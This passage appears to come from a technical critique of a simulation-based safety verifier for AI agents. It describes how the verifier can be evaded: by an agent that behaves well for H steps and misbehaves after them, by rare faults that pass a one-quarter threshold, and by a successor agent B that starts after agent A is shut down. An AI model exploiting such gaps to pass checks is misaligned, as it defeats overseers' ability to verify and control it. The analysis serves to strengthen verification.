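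The formal claim concerns agents with exactly zero probability of misbehaving within H steps, but the proof supports a weaker claim. The verifier classifies an agent as safe if its estimate of that probability is below one quarter, so an agent that misbehaves in one run out of a hundred would normally pass. More simulations would help, but even without added noise, a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in a thousand runs requires about 3,000 simulations.

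An agent that behaves well for H steps and misbehaves at step H + 1 passes every simulation, no matter how many the verifier runs. If B starts work only after people have switched off A, the simulation must therefore include A's shutdown and continue long enough afterwards to show how B behaves. The verifier also needs a description of B and its surroundings, so it can't check the office script until someone realises that the script contains an agent.
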